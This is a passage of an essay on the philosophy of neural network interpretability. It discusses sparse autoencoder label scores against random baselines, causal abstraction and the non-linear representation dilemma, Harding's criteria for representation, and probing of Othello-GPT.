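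In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every depth tested. The random versions of the smaller models had lower scores, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between the trained and random versions of a one-layer model. To check that the scoring could produce low scores, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random pattern each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent pattern. The scores fell nearly to chance.

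This is probably because even a random network produces a similar pattern each time it processes the same token. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active almost only on the word "Paris", and "the word Paris" is an accurate label for it. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features tended to be active on only one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, they were active on more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if training produces more abstract features. The scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues add that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained networks, and their measure suggests that they do.

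Under some theories of content, a feature of a random network represents nothing, even if its label is accurate. The feature carries information about a word, which is enough for the simplest theories. But other theories require it to have a function, and it cannot have acquired one from training because the network is untrained.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, leaving the language model unchanged and randomising parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The average detection score was about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. Features in the restricted versions had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

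This result is less alarming than it sounds because the directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning, and the part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature is active could learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed that part at random instead, so that training could adjust only the threshold for activity, about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. Scores therefore respond to learning in the autoencoder, but not reliably enough to prove that it occurred. Anyone who reports a label score should also run the same procedure on a random network or a random autoencoder, which takes few resources.

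### The elephant in the data

A feature extracted from a trained network can have an accurate label and still not be something the network computes with. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model in this way. Suppose a network processes pictures of blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder will tend to learn four features, one for each combination, because then only one has to be active for each picture instead of two. "Blue square" would be an accurate label for one of them, but no later layer uses "blue square" as a single feature.

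Lucius Bushnaq, a developer of parameter decomposition, gives a harder example in which the network uses both kinds of feature. He imagines a language model that stores a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, so "elephant" is a particular combination of fifty values. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read single attributes, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room could be a problem for people with allergies. The model might also use the size direction for houses and economies.

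If researchers describe this activity with a thousand animal features, the circuits for animal facts look simple, but a circuit that uses size has a small connection to every animal. If they use the fifty attributes instead, the size circuit looks simple, but the elephant circuit has fifty connections. Putting all 1,050 features into one dictionary doesn't solve the problem. The animal features alone add up to the whole activity, and so do the attribute features, so using both at full strength would count everything twice. Halving the strengths would fix the total, but the strengths would then no longer match the values that the circuits use.

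In the animal dictionary, the label "elephant" could correctly identify which texts activate the feature and so get a perfect score on every test of inputs. But it would misrepresent the size circuit, which responds to the same activity without distinguishing an elephant from a large house. The label marks a distinction in the data that only some of the network's computations use.

Some readers objected that a model of this kind has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes. Bushnaq replied that the elephant direction is still special because certain circuits read exactly that direction. This is a good reply, and it explains why label scores can't settle the matter, since they don't measure what reads a feature. The example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in real models. A feature that the network never reads could still be useful to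 people, for instance to detect blue squares. But *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that it might mislead even someone who only wants to monitor a model, because it has no clean causal relation to what the model is doing.

### Who gets the blame for a mismatch

Label scores also have a limitation that better sampling would not remove. The score goes down when a feature is active on a passage that the label doesn't fit, so the mismatch is always counted as an error in the label rather than in the feature.

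For the Paris feature, the label "the French capital" is wrong about the 50 passages out of 1,000 that concern Paris, Texas, or Paris of Troy. "Anything or anyone called Paris" is right about all of them, so it will usually score higher, even though on a theory like Shea's those 50 activations could be the feature's own mistakes. Researchers who always keep the best-scoring label will therefore tend to choose descriptions under which features never make mistakes. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and the scoring method usually resolves it in favour of the broader content.

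On Egan's view, this is not a problem if the broader label suits the researcher's purpose. A high score, on a fair sample of passages and well above what a random network achieves, is good evidence that a description predicts when a feature is active in text of that kind. But to support a claim about content, such as that a model went wrong because it misrepresented something, a researcher would also have to find out how the rest of the network uses the feature. For example, later layers might treat its activity as a sign of the French capital even when the passage is about Texas.

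## Whether structure alone singles out one description

To find out how the rest of a network uses a feature, researchers propose an algorithm that gives the feature a role and check whether the network implements that algorithm. The view that structural description is enough depends on this check giving a definite result. If several quite different algorithms fit the network equally well, researchers need something other than its structure to choose between them, and content is an obvious candidate.

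### Two routes to one result

The usual check is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with two translations. One of them, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

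$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same state. It would not be enough for the algorithm to match the network's ordinary answers, because very different algorithms can give the same answers.

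### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists test abstract thinking in children and animals with a task in which the subject judges whether two pairs of objects agree, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Two circles agree with two squares, and a circle and a square agree with a star and a triangle, but two circles do not agree with a star and a triangle. An obvious algorithm is to check whether the objects in the left pair match, do the same for the right pair, and then compare the two results.

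Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that does this when each object is a 0 or a 1. Its first layer has four units:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

If the left pair matches, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. Their sum, *p*, is therefore 1 when the left pair differs, and the sum of *h*₃ and *h*₄, *q*, is 1 when the right pair differs. The second layer computes max(0, *p*−*q*), max(0, *q*−*p*), *p* and *q*, and the output is

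$$Y=\max\bigl(0,\;|p-q|-0.99\,p-0.99\,q\bigr)$$

A *Y* of 0 means "yes, the pairs agree", and anything above 0 means "no". The last two weights have to be negative because with +0.99, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98, and the output would wrongly be "no". A larger network of the same kind in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also subtracts these terms.

The translation from the network to the algorithm sets the left verdict to "same" when *h*₁ equals *h*₂ and the right verdict to "same" when *h*₃ equals *h*₄. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The table shows two ordinary runs and one interchange intervention, in which the network runs on the input 1, 0, 1, 1 but *h*₃ and *h*₄ are set to the values they take on the input 0, 0, 0, 1.

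| Input | First layer | Second layer | *Y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 with *h*₃ and *h*₄ from 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

The other route starts with the algorithm. On 1, 0, 1, 1, its left verdict is "different" and its right verdict is "same". The intervention translates into changing the right verdict to "different". The verdicts then agree, so the algorithm also answers yes. This is a good test because neither input produces a yes on its own, so the swap cannot have just copied a yes from the other input.

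Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. For this network it is 100 per cent.

### Why trained networks need a rotation

Training usually spreads each variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a model that checks whether two inputs are both 1. The model rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees and stores the result in two units, so (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34) and (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94).

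Suppose a researcher runs the model on 1, 0 and tries to change the second input to 1 by copying the second unit's value from a run on 0, 1. The result is (0.94, 0.94), which doesn't correspond to any pair of inputs, and the model outputs no. If the researcher instead turns the axes back by 20 degrees, sets the second coordinate to 1 and turns the axes forward again, the result is (1.28, 0.60), the point for 1, 1, and the model outputs yes.

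Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search looks for it by trial and correction. Researchers decide how many dimensions each variable of the algorithm gets, swap activity along those dimensions, and adjust the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's. In 2024 Geiger and other colleagues applied the method to a network that had learned the task with two pairs. They could not find sets of neurons that matched the two verdicts, but they found a match after rotating a hidden layer's activation space.

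The definition allows any one-to-one translation of the network's states, however complicated. It isn't limited to rotations, which seem harmless because they describe the same activity along different axes.

### A comparison that the circuit never makes

Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that solves the same task differently. One part compares the left pair. Another computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies that answer. No part compares the right pair.

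The circuit nevertheless translates perfectly into the algorithm with two comparisons. The left verdict stays as it is. The right verdict is "same" if the left verdict is "same" and the final answer is yes, or if the left verdict is "different" and the final answer is no. Otherwise it is "different". On 1, 0, 1, 1, for instance, the left verdict is "different" and the answer is no, so the translation correctly gives "same" for the right pair.

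Interventions also translate, but awkwardly. Fixing the left verdict at "same" requires fixing the part that compares the left pair and also replacing the answering part's rule with one that depends only on the right pair, which is closer to rebuilding the circuit than to intervening on it.

A simple intervention would distinguish the circuit from the algorithm. Changing only the circuit's left comparison leaves the answer the same because nothing else in the circuit uses it, whereas changing the left verdict in the algorithm always reverses the answer. So structure distinguishes the two if researchers decide beforehand what the parts are and intervene only on those. With trained networks, however, they can't insist that the parts are the neurons, and once they allow other ways of dividing up the activity, they need a reason to limit which ones they allow.

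### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If researchers may apply any one-to-one map to the activations of each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as strings of text do.
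- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the network can reach on real inputs, including interchange interventions. Its assumptions are fairly mild. If we ignore rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers before training. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

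The assumptions suggest roughly how such a map could work. Because each input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. It can identify which inputs produced a swapped state, look up the algorithm's output for them, and substitute an activation that makes the network produce that output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a naive account, a physical system carries out almost any computation, because one can always pair its states with a program's steps. Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's arguments, because causal abstraction already includes such requirements.

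Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps. They began with a small network for the task with two pairs. When the maps were rotations, the algorithm with two comparisons fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. When the maps were non-linear, each a small reversible neural network, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. Whether the comparisons seemed easiest to find early in the network therefore depended on the kind of map. Even with an untrained network, the most complex maps reached an accuracy of over 80 per cent.

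One exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for it, and they may be right, but "any algorithm" is still an exaggeration in practice.

They also tested language models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet with non-linear maps the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model began to succeed after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex map the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly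 from the start. When the map was a rotation, accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

The results on untrained models are more troubling than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. An untrained model can't identify who should receive the coin, so much of the ability that the experiment seems to find in the model must come from the map. In another experiment, accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to train the map, so the map had apparently learned something about particular names.

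### One device, two functions

Ambiguity can come from how we group physical states into symbols, as well as from complicated maps. Shagrir points out that different groupings of the same states can yield different computations. Suppose a device has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. To describe the device with zeros and ones, an engineer has to decide whether the middle voltage counts as a zero or a one.

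| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device computes AND with the grouping in the third column, since the output is 1 only if both inputs are, and OR with the grouping in the last column. Each grouping needs only one threshold and is correct for all nine combinations of inputs.

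A structuralist can reply that the full description includes all three voltages, and that AND and OR are two ways of leaving out detail. This is a good reply for a device with nine cases. But a language model has billions of weights, so any usable explanation of it must leave out some detail, and the full structure permits more than one choice of what to leave out.

### Several decompositions of real models

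Researchers have found similar ambiguity in ordinary models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the number of San Francisco features increased as the dictionary grew. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues as evidence that the features of a sparse autoencoder are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. It also cites a more encouraging result by Gerasimov and colleagues: when several autoencoders are trained independently, individual features may differ between them, but the subspaces they occupy (sets of directions together with all their mixtures) tend to recur. Much of the instability may therefore lie in how each autoencoder divides up a subspace rather than in which subspaces it finds.

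Circuits have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several circuits can match one algorithm and several algorithms can match one circuit, according to Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). This holds whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or start with a circuit and interpret it.

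Circuits can even consist of different kinds of parts. Most researchers had assumed that single neurons were a poor basis for circuits and used sparse autoencoder features instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

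Each circuit was judged by two tests. The model's preference for the correct verb should survive when everything outside the circuit is held at its average activity, and disappear when the circuit itself is held at its average. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, so they were about as small and as accurate as circuits built from autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because of how researchers measured neurons. Arora and colleagues recorded each neuron's activity before the layer's last matrix mixes it with other neurons' activity. The resulting circuits were about a hundred times smaller than those found by recording it afterwards. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. The apparent size of a circuit therefore depends on the measuring method as well as the model.

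Arora and colleagues prefer neurons because an autoencoder reproduces a model's activity imperfectly, and nobody can interpret the error. This is a reasonable argument for neurons, but it doesn't make the feature circuits false. A feature is a mixture of neurons, so the two circuits may describe the same computation in different units. The two approaches also agreed on a harder task, in which a model must get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons corresponded to steps such as "from the city to the state", much as learned features had in earlier work on another model. If both approaches find the same steps, the choice between neurons and features matters less.

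### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva propose studying that coarser account directly, by asking whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying the interpretation. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map turns one into the other. The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, as expected if the two networks shared an interpretation.

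The method was tested on 600 networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks came from six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01. Language models showed a similar pattern on sentences about giving something to someone. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

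These results support the structural view. All the small networks gave nearly the same answers, and the difference between sorting and counting still appeared without anyone specifying what the numbers stood for. But the method relies on linear similarity. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that if unrestricted maps were allowed, a counting algorithm would also fit many of the sorting networks. Sun and Toneva also acknowledge that equivalence has to be relative to a chosen level of detail, because definitions that avoid this choice lead to absurd results. The 0.43 for different sorting algorithms illustrates this, since a researcher could reasonably treat them as one algorithm or as four.

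### Allowing only simple maps

The most common remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This makes structural sense because a layer of a network typically starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a later layer can easily read a variable that lies along a direction. The rest of the network may be unable to use a variable that only a ten-layer map can extract. The rule would also exclude the translation that finds a missing comparison, because no weighted sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1 equals 1 exactly when they match.

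However, some networks store variables nonlinearly. In a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues, small networks learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. They used a vector's direction to store each symbol and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. A search limited to linear maps would miss this. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but much of the research on these models assumes linear maps from the start, so it could have missed such cases.

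Sutter and colleagues see no principled solution. Allowing non-linear maps means trading a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a theory of how to balance the two. Researchers who worked with probes debated the same trade-off years earlier and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for their language models because these maps became more accurate as the models improved, but they concede that they can't justify this choice formally. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that the maps were doing part of the task.

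The dilemma is real, but it is less severe in practice because a researcher can run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network and report both results, as with label scores. This comparison would have shown that the perfect scores for the sentences about giving were misleading, though it doesn't identify a single correct map.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Another sensible safeguard is to require that a map work on inputs that weren't used to find it. This catches maps that have memorised particular names. Geiger and colleagues treat it as central because they think a good explanation should help predict what a system does in new situations.

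But the remedy depends on which inputs count as new. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on new sentences with familiar names and badly on new names. Suppose a child who can compare shapes and faces fails on arrows. According to Geiger and colleagues, we should conclude that the child's internal state represented sameness only within a limited range, if at all. But someone must first decide that arrows belong to the same task, which requires an understanding of the task that the child's brain doesn't supply.

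Testing new inputs also can't help us choose between two descriptions that are both correct for every input. The device with three voltages computes AND under one grouping of the voltages and OR under the other, for every input. The circuit without a right-hand comparison has only sixteen possible inputs, and its translation is exact on all of them.

### Living with several descriptions

Perhaps researchers don't need a single description. In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond (2022) argues that computational explanations work because they help scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for. On his account, we can understand how these explanations help without a theory of what computation is. It would then be unsurprising if two different models of one system were both useful.

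Geiger and colleagues also see a benefit in the theorem, because its proof shows how to control the network in terms of each algorithm's variables. For instance, one could make the network act as if the left pair matched. They favour a theory of causal explanation on which an explanation should provide this kind of control. They are therefore inclined to say that a network implements any algorithm that is an abstraction of it under some translation, though they accept that many people will feel this is wrong for the circuit with the missing comparison. They add that the method of control may be too complicated for anyone to use.

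An engineer can accept both AND and OR as descriptions of the device without contradiction, because each follows from the device's full table by ignoring a distinction. The same may be true of describing a network as a circuit of neurons and as a circuit of features. But a description should be rejected if the translation itself performs the computation, as it must for the untrained language models, because accepting it would hide the difference between a model that has learned a task and one that hasn't.

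### Letting content choose

Shagrir thinks that people often need to know more than the fact that both descriptions are available. In his example, a robot arm has a gate whose output voltage is high when at least one of its two input voltages is high. In one arrangement, a high voltage at one input means pressure on the left side of the gripping surface, and a high voltage at the other means pressure on the right. A high output therefore means pressure on at least one side, and describing the gate as OR explains what the arm does. In another arrangement, low voltages signal pressure, so a low output means pressure on both sides, and describing the same gate as AND explains what the arm does.

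Shagrir holds that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. This is a problem for Egan, who regards the computation as real and everyday content as a gloss, because if content fixes the computation, the computation is partly a gloss too. Shagrir mentions rival answers that appeal to the gate's causal relations to nearby parts, to the environment, or to the explainer's purposes. A structuralist could also say, without mentioning representation, that high voltages accompany pressure in one arrangement and low voltages do in the other. All of these answers except the appeal to purposes still rely on facts outside the gate.

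Relying on content of this kind isn't circular, because the inputs get their content from pressure on the arm, whatever anyone later concludes about the gate. Geiger and colleagues likewise assume that their network's inputs and outputs already have content, such as shapes and a yes-or-no answer.

But this content doesn't settle whether a network compares both pairs. The algorithm with two comparisons and the circuit without the right-hand one take the same four objects and give the same answers, so their inputs and outputs can have the same content. Choosing between them requires knowing whether some internal state represents that the right-hand pair matches. Geiger and colleagues hold that an internal state often gets such content from its causal role in an algorithm that the system carries out. If so, it would be circular to cite the content to show that the system carries out this algorithm.

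The usual tests for representation don't remove the circularity. Harding's criteria require that a state carry information about something, that the system use the information, and that the state be able to misrepresent. Geiger and colleagues argue that the circuit meets all three once one allows the translation. The translated right verdict always matches the facts in an ordinary run, changing it changes the answer, and one can set it to the wrong value. One can object that the circuit never uses this verdict and that the answer changes only because someone has rebuilt the part that produces it. This objection is convincing, but it is structural, because it concerns the circuit's parts and which interventions are fair.

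A theory that bases content on training is less independent than it looks, because one has to know what the parts are before asking what training preserved them for. In the circuit's own terms, nothing uses the left comparison, so training could not have preserved it for its effect on the answer. But in the translated terms, the left verdict does affect the answer, and someone could claim that training preserved it for that reason.

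So researchers can use content to choose between descriptions of parts they have already identified, as with the gate in the robot arm, but they can't identify the parts from content alone. They may still start from a guess about content, as Mace and Roskies say neuroscientists do. They then need a check that doesn't presuppose the guess, such as running a plain ablation of the supposed part or trying the same map on an untrained network.

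## Whether content attributions are borne out by behaviour

A researcher who has a guess about what part of a network represents can test that guess against the network's behaviour. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for such a test. On her account, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activity could misrepresent the property. She takes these criteria from ideas that many philosophical theories share, and doesn't claim that they amount to a complete theory of representation.

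### Three criteria and three tests

Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children" with either "waves" or "wave", and a researcher thinks that a middle layer represents whether the subject is singular or plural. To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to read the subject's number from that layer. The information that the activity *h* carries about the property *Z* is

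$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before one looks at the activity and *H*(*Z*|*h*) is the uncertainty afterwards. If half the subjects are plural, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss on new sentences can't be lower than *H*(*Z*|*h*), so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits.

Successful probing proves very little about what a layer represents. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the activations of a model like BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that different sentences always produce different activations. The network computes its activations from the sentence, so it can't add information, and the assumption means that it doesn't lose any. If successful probing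 were enough for representation, as in the strong assumption that Davies and Khakzar describe, a layer could represent almost anything that someone could work out from the sentence.

To test for use, the researcher reduces the information about grammatical number, leaves other information alone, and checks whether the model gets worse at choosing the verb. Nobody can directly observe how the later layers interpret the activity, so Harding uses probes as substitutes for those layers. She suggests using only probes that are plausible substitutes, for instance linear ones that are no larger than necessary. The change must make all of these probes less certain about number. A probe that gave "singular" a probability of 90 per cent (0.47 bits of uncertainty) might now give it 50 per cent (1 bit). Probes for other properties, such as the sentence's grammatical structure, should give nearly the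 same answers as before.

The output must also get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. If the model originally gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If the model now gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its output has changed but still distinguishes singular from plural.

Harding illustrates the third test with an imagined case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb, and so changes the activity until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the original activity probably misrepresented the word. An interchange intervention would be less suitable here because it brings in activity from another sentence,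 which the researcher would already have to know BERT had represented correctly.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to Harding's third criterion because accuracy and success don't always go together. A rabbit that runs from every shadow is usually wrong about foxes but may live longer than a more accurate rabbit. The paper concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and that a test for representation needn't mention misrepresentation. It also objects that Harding ties every representation to a task, which makes the findings less general. The first objection is correct about overall success, but Harding's test concerns particular failures. If correcting the activity doesn't improve the answer, the researcher learns that the failure came from somewhere else. The second objection identifies a real limitation, since a layer that helps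 with verbs might not play the same role in translation, and researchers would have to test both.

### Erasing one property and disturbing another

Iterative null-space projection is a popular way to test whether a model uses a property. Researchers train a linear probe for the property, remove all activity along the directions that the probe reads, and repeat with a new probe on what remains until no linear probe succeeds. If the model then performs worse, they conclude that it was using the property. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes a related experiment from 2021. Researchers edited BERT's activity at a missing verb so that it wrongly indicated whether the verb was inside a relative clause, then checked how this affected BERT's choice between the singular and plural forms.

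Harding argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because removing one property's directions can also change the information the activity carries about another. Suppose the activity has two coordinates, *a* and *b*. One probe reads the subject's number as *a*, and another reads some other property as 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*. For activity of (1, 0.5), the readings are 1 and 1.1. Removing the first direction leaves (0, 0.5), and the readings become 0 and 0.3. If the model now chooses the wrong verb, the cause could be the loss of either property. Removing one property's direction leaves the other's reading unchanged only if the two directions are perpendicular, and the directions can't all be perpendicular when there are more properties than dimensions.

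This can happen even if the two properties aren't correlated in the text. Correlation creates a separate problem. If every plural subject in the test sentences is also a person, an experiment on those sentences can't show whether the model uses number or personhood, even if the model stores them in perpendicular directions. Researchers can deal with this by adding sentences with plural subjects that aren't people. If they still can't change one property without changing the other, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which property the activity represents.

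The method can also remove too little. Non-linear probes sometimes still read a property after linear probes no longer can, so if behaviour doesn't change, the model may be using information that the projection missed. According to *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023), removing several properties leaves fewer dimensions each time and may make the activity unusable, and in one version of the method the result depends on the order of removal.

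A partial control is to remove the same number of random directions and compare the effects. This shows whether the chosen directions matter more than others, but not what they stand for. Harding suggests a method better suited to that question, in which researchers would gradually adjust the activity to change one probe's output, with a penalty for changing the outputs of other probes. They would still have to decide which other properties to include, so the test could only support a content attribution over the alternatives they had considered.

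### Claims and the evidence for them

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Associational claims are about whether two things go together, interventional claims are about what happens on average when somebody changes one of them, and counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't automatically support a claim at the next. Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

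| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Activity in this layer predicts refusal | Recorded activity and a record of which requests the model refused | Whether the layer helps to produce refusals |
| Interventional | Changing this activity makes refusal more likely | Runs with and without the change on many prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the change works on new kinds of prompt |
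| Counterfactual | The model would have refused this harmful request if this activity had been different | The same prompt with that specific change | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Harding's criteria fit these levels fairly well. A probe gives associational evidence that information is present, and ablation gives interventional evidence that it is used. The claim "BERT would have accepted this sentence if it had represented 'waltzes' as a noun" is counterfactual. A label score is only associational, since it measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often report such evidence as if it showed that the feature corresponds to the concept in the label.

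They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic about the simplest counterfactuals, since a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt twice and change one number. The difficulty is in describing the change. It is easy to check what would have happened if 40 particular numbers had been different, but checking what would have happened if the model had represented a word as a noun also requires evidence that the change affected only how the model represented the word's part of speech.

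### The Othello board

Othello-GPT is a good case for Harding's criteria because there is a definite fact about what is on each square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it in 2022 to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Their probes accurately identified what was on each square, which meets the criterion of information. Probes for a similar network with random weights did far worse, so the result wasn't only due to the probes.

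Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its representation of the board by changing its activity until a probe decoded a different disc on one square. If the network uses the representation, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Its predictions differed from those moves by about 2.7 moves on average without the intervention and by about 0.1 with it. The method worked even for arrangements of discs that can't arise in a legal game. This is strong evidence of use, because the network couldn't have learned the right answers for those boards from its training games.

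The evidence on misrepresentation is more limited. The experiment shows that the activity can stand for a board that isn't the real one, with predictable effects on the network's moves, and Harding's definition requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. But her test for an actual misrepresentation would be to take a game in which the network predicts an illegal move, correct the square that the probe identifies as wrong, and check whether the prediction becomes legal. The network rarely predicts illegal moves, so there are few cases to test.

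Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes because they were looking for black and white discs. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Let *m* be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then

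$$\text{colour}=m\times t$$

where +1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives this product in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them. The network itself has no need for the colour, since the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and his colleagues could also change the network's predictions by adding or subtracting a simple direction.

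Describing discs as black or white gives the same information as describing them as "mine" or "theirs" once one knows whose turn it is. If Black is to move, turning "mine" into "theirs" also turns a black disc into a white one, so changing one square on one board doesn't show which description of the content is right. A better control would change only the internal signal for whose turn it is. A network that stored colours should then predict the other player's legal moves, while one that stored "mine" and "theirs" should make the same predictions as before.

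The researchers needed a hypothesis about content to train their probes, and the wrong hypothesis made a simple code look complicated. But someone could have found the code without the idea of "mine". Probes for colour trained separately on odd and even moves would have pointed in nearly opposite directions, which is a structural clue. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks for Othello and chess, without giving the autoencoders any information about the rules. Many of the resulting features corresponded to facts about the board, though linear probes recovered the board more completely. Karvonen and colleagues still needed a list of board properties to recognise what the features corresponded to.

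Later work makes it less clear that "the network has a model of the board" is the best summary. In 2024, researchers studying individual neurons found many narrow rules for particular groups of squares, but no single general procedure for updating the board. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to output whole boards. Its boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong ones allowed the same next moves as the right ones. These findings suggest that the network tracks the board mainly as far as this helps it predict the next move, and that it would not use an accurate board for other tasks. They don't undermine the evidence that it uses information about squares to predict moves.

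### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

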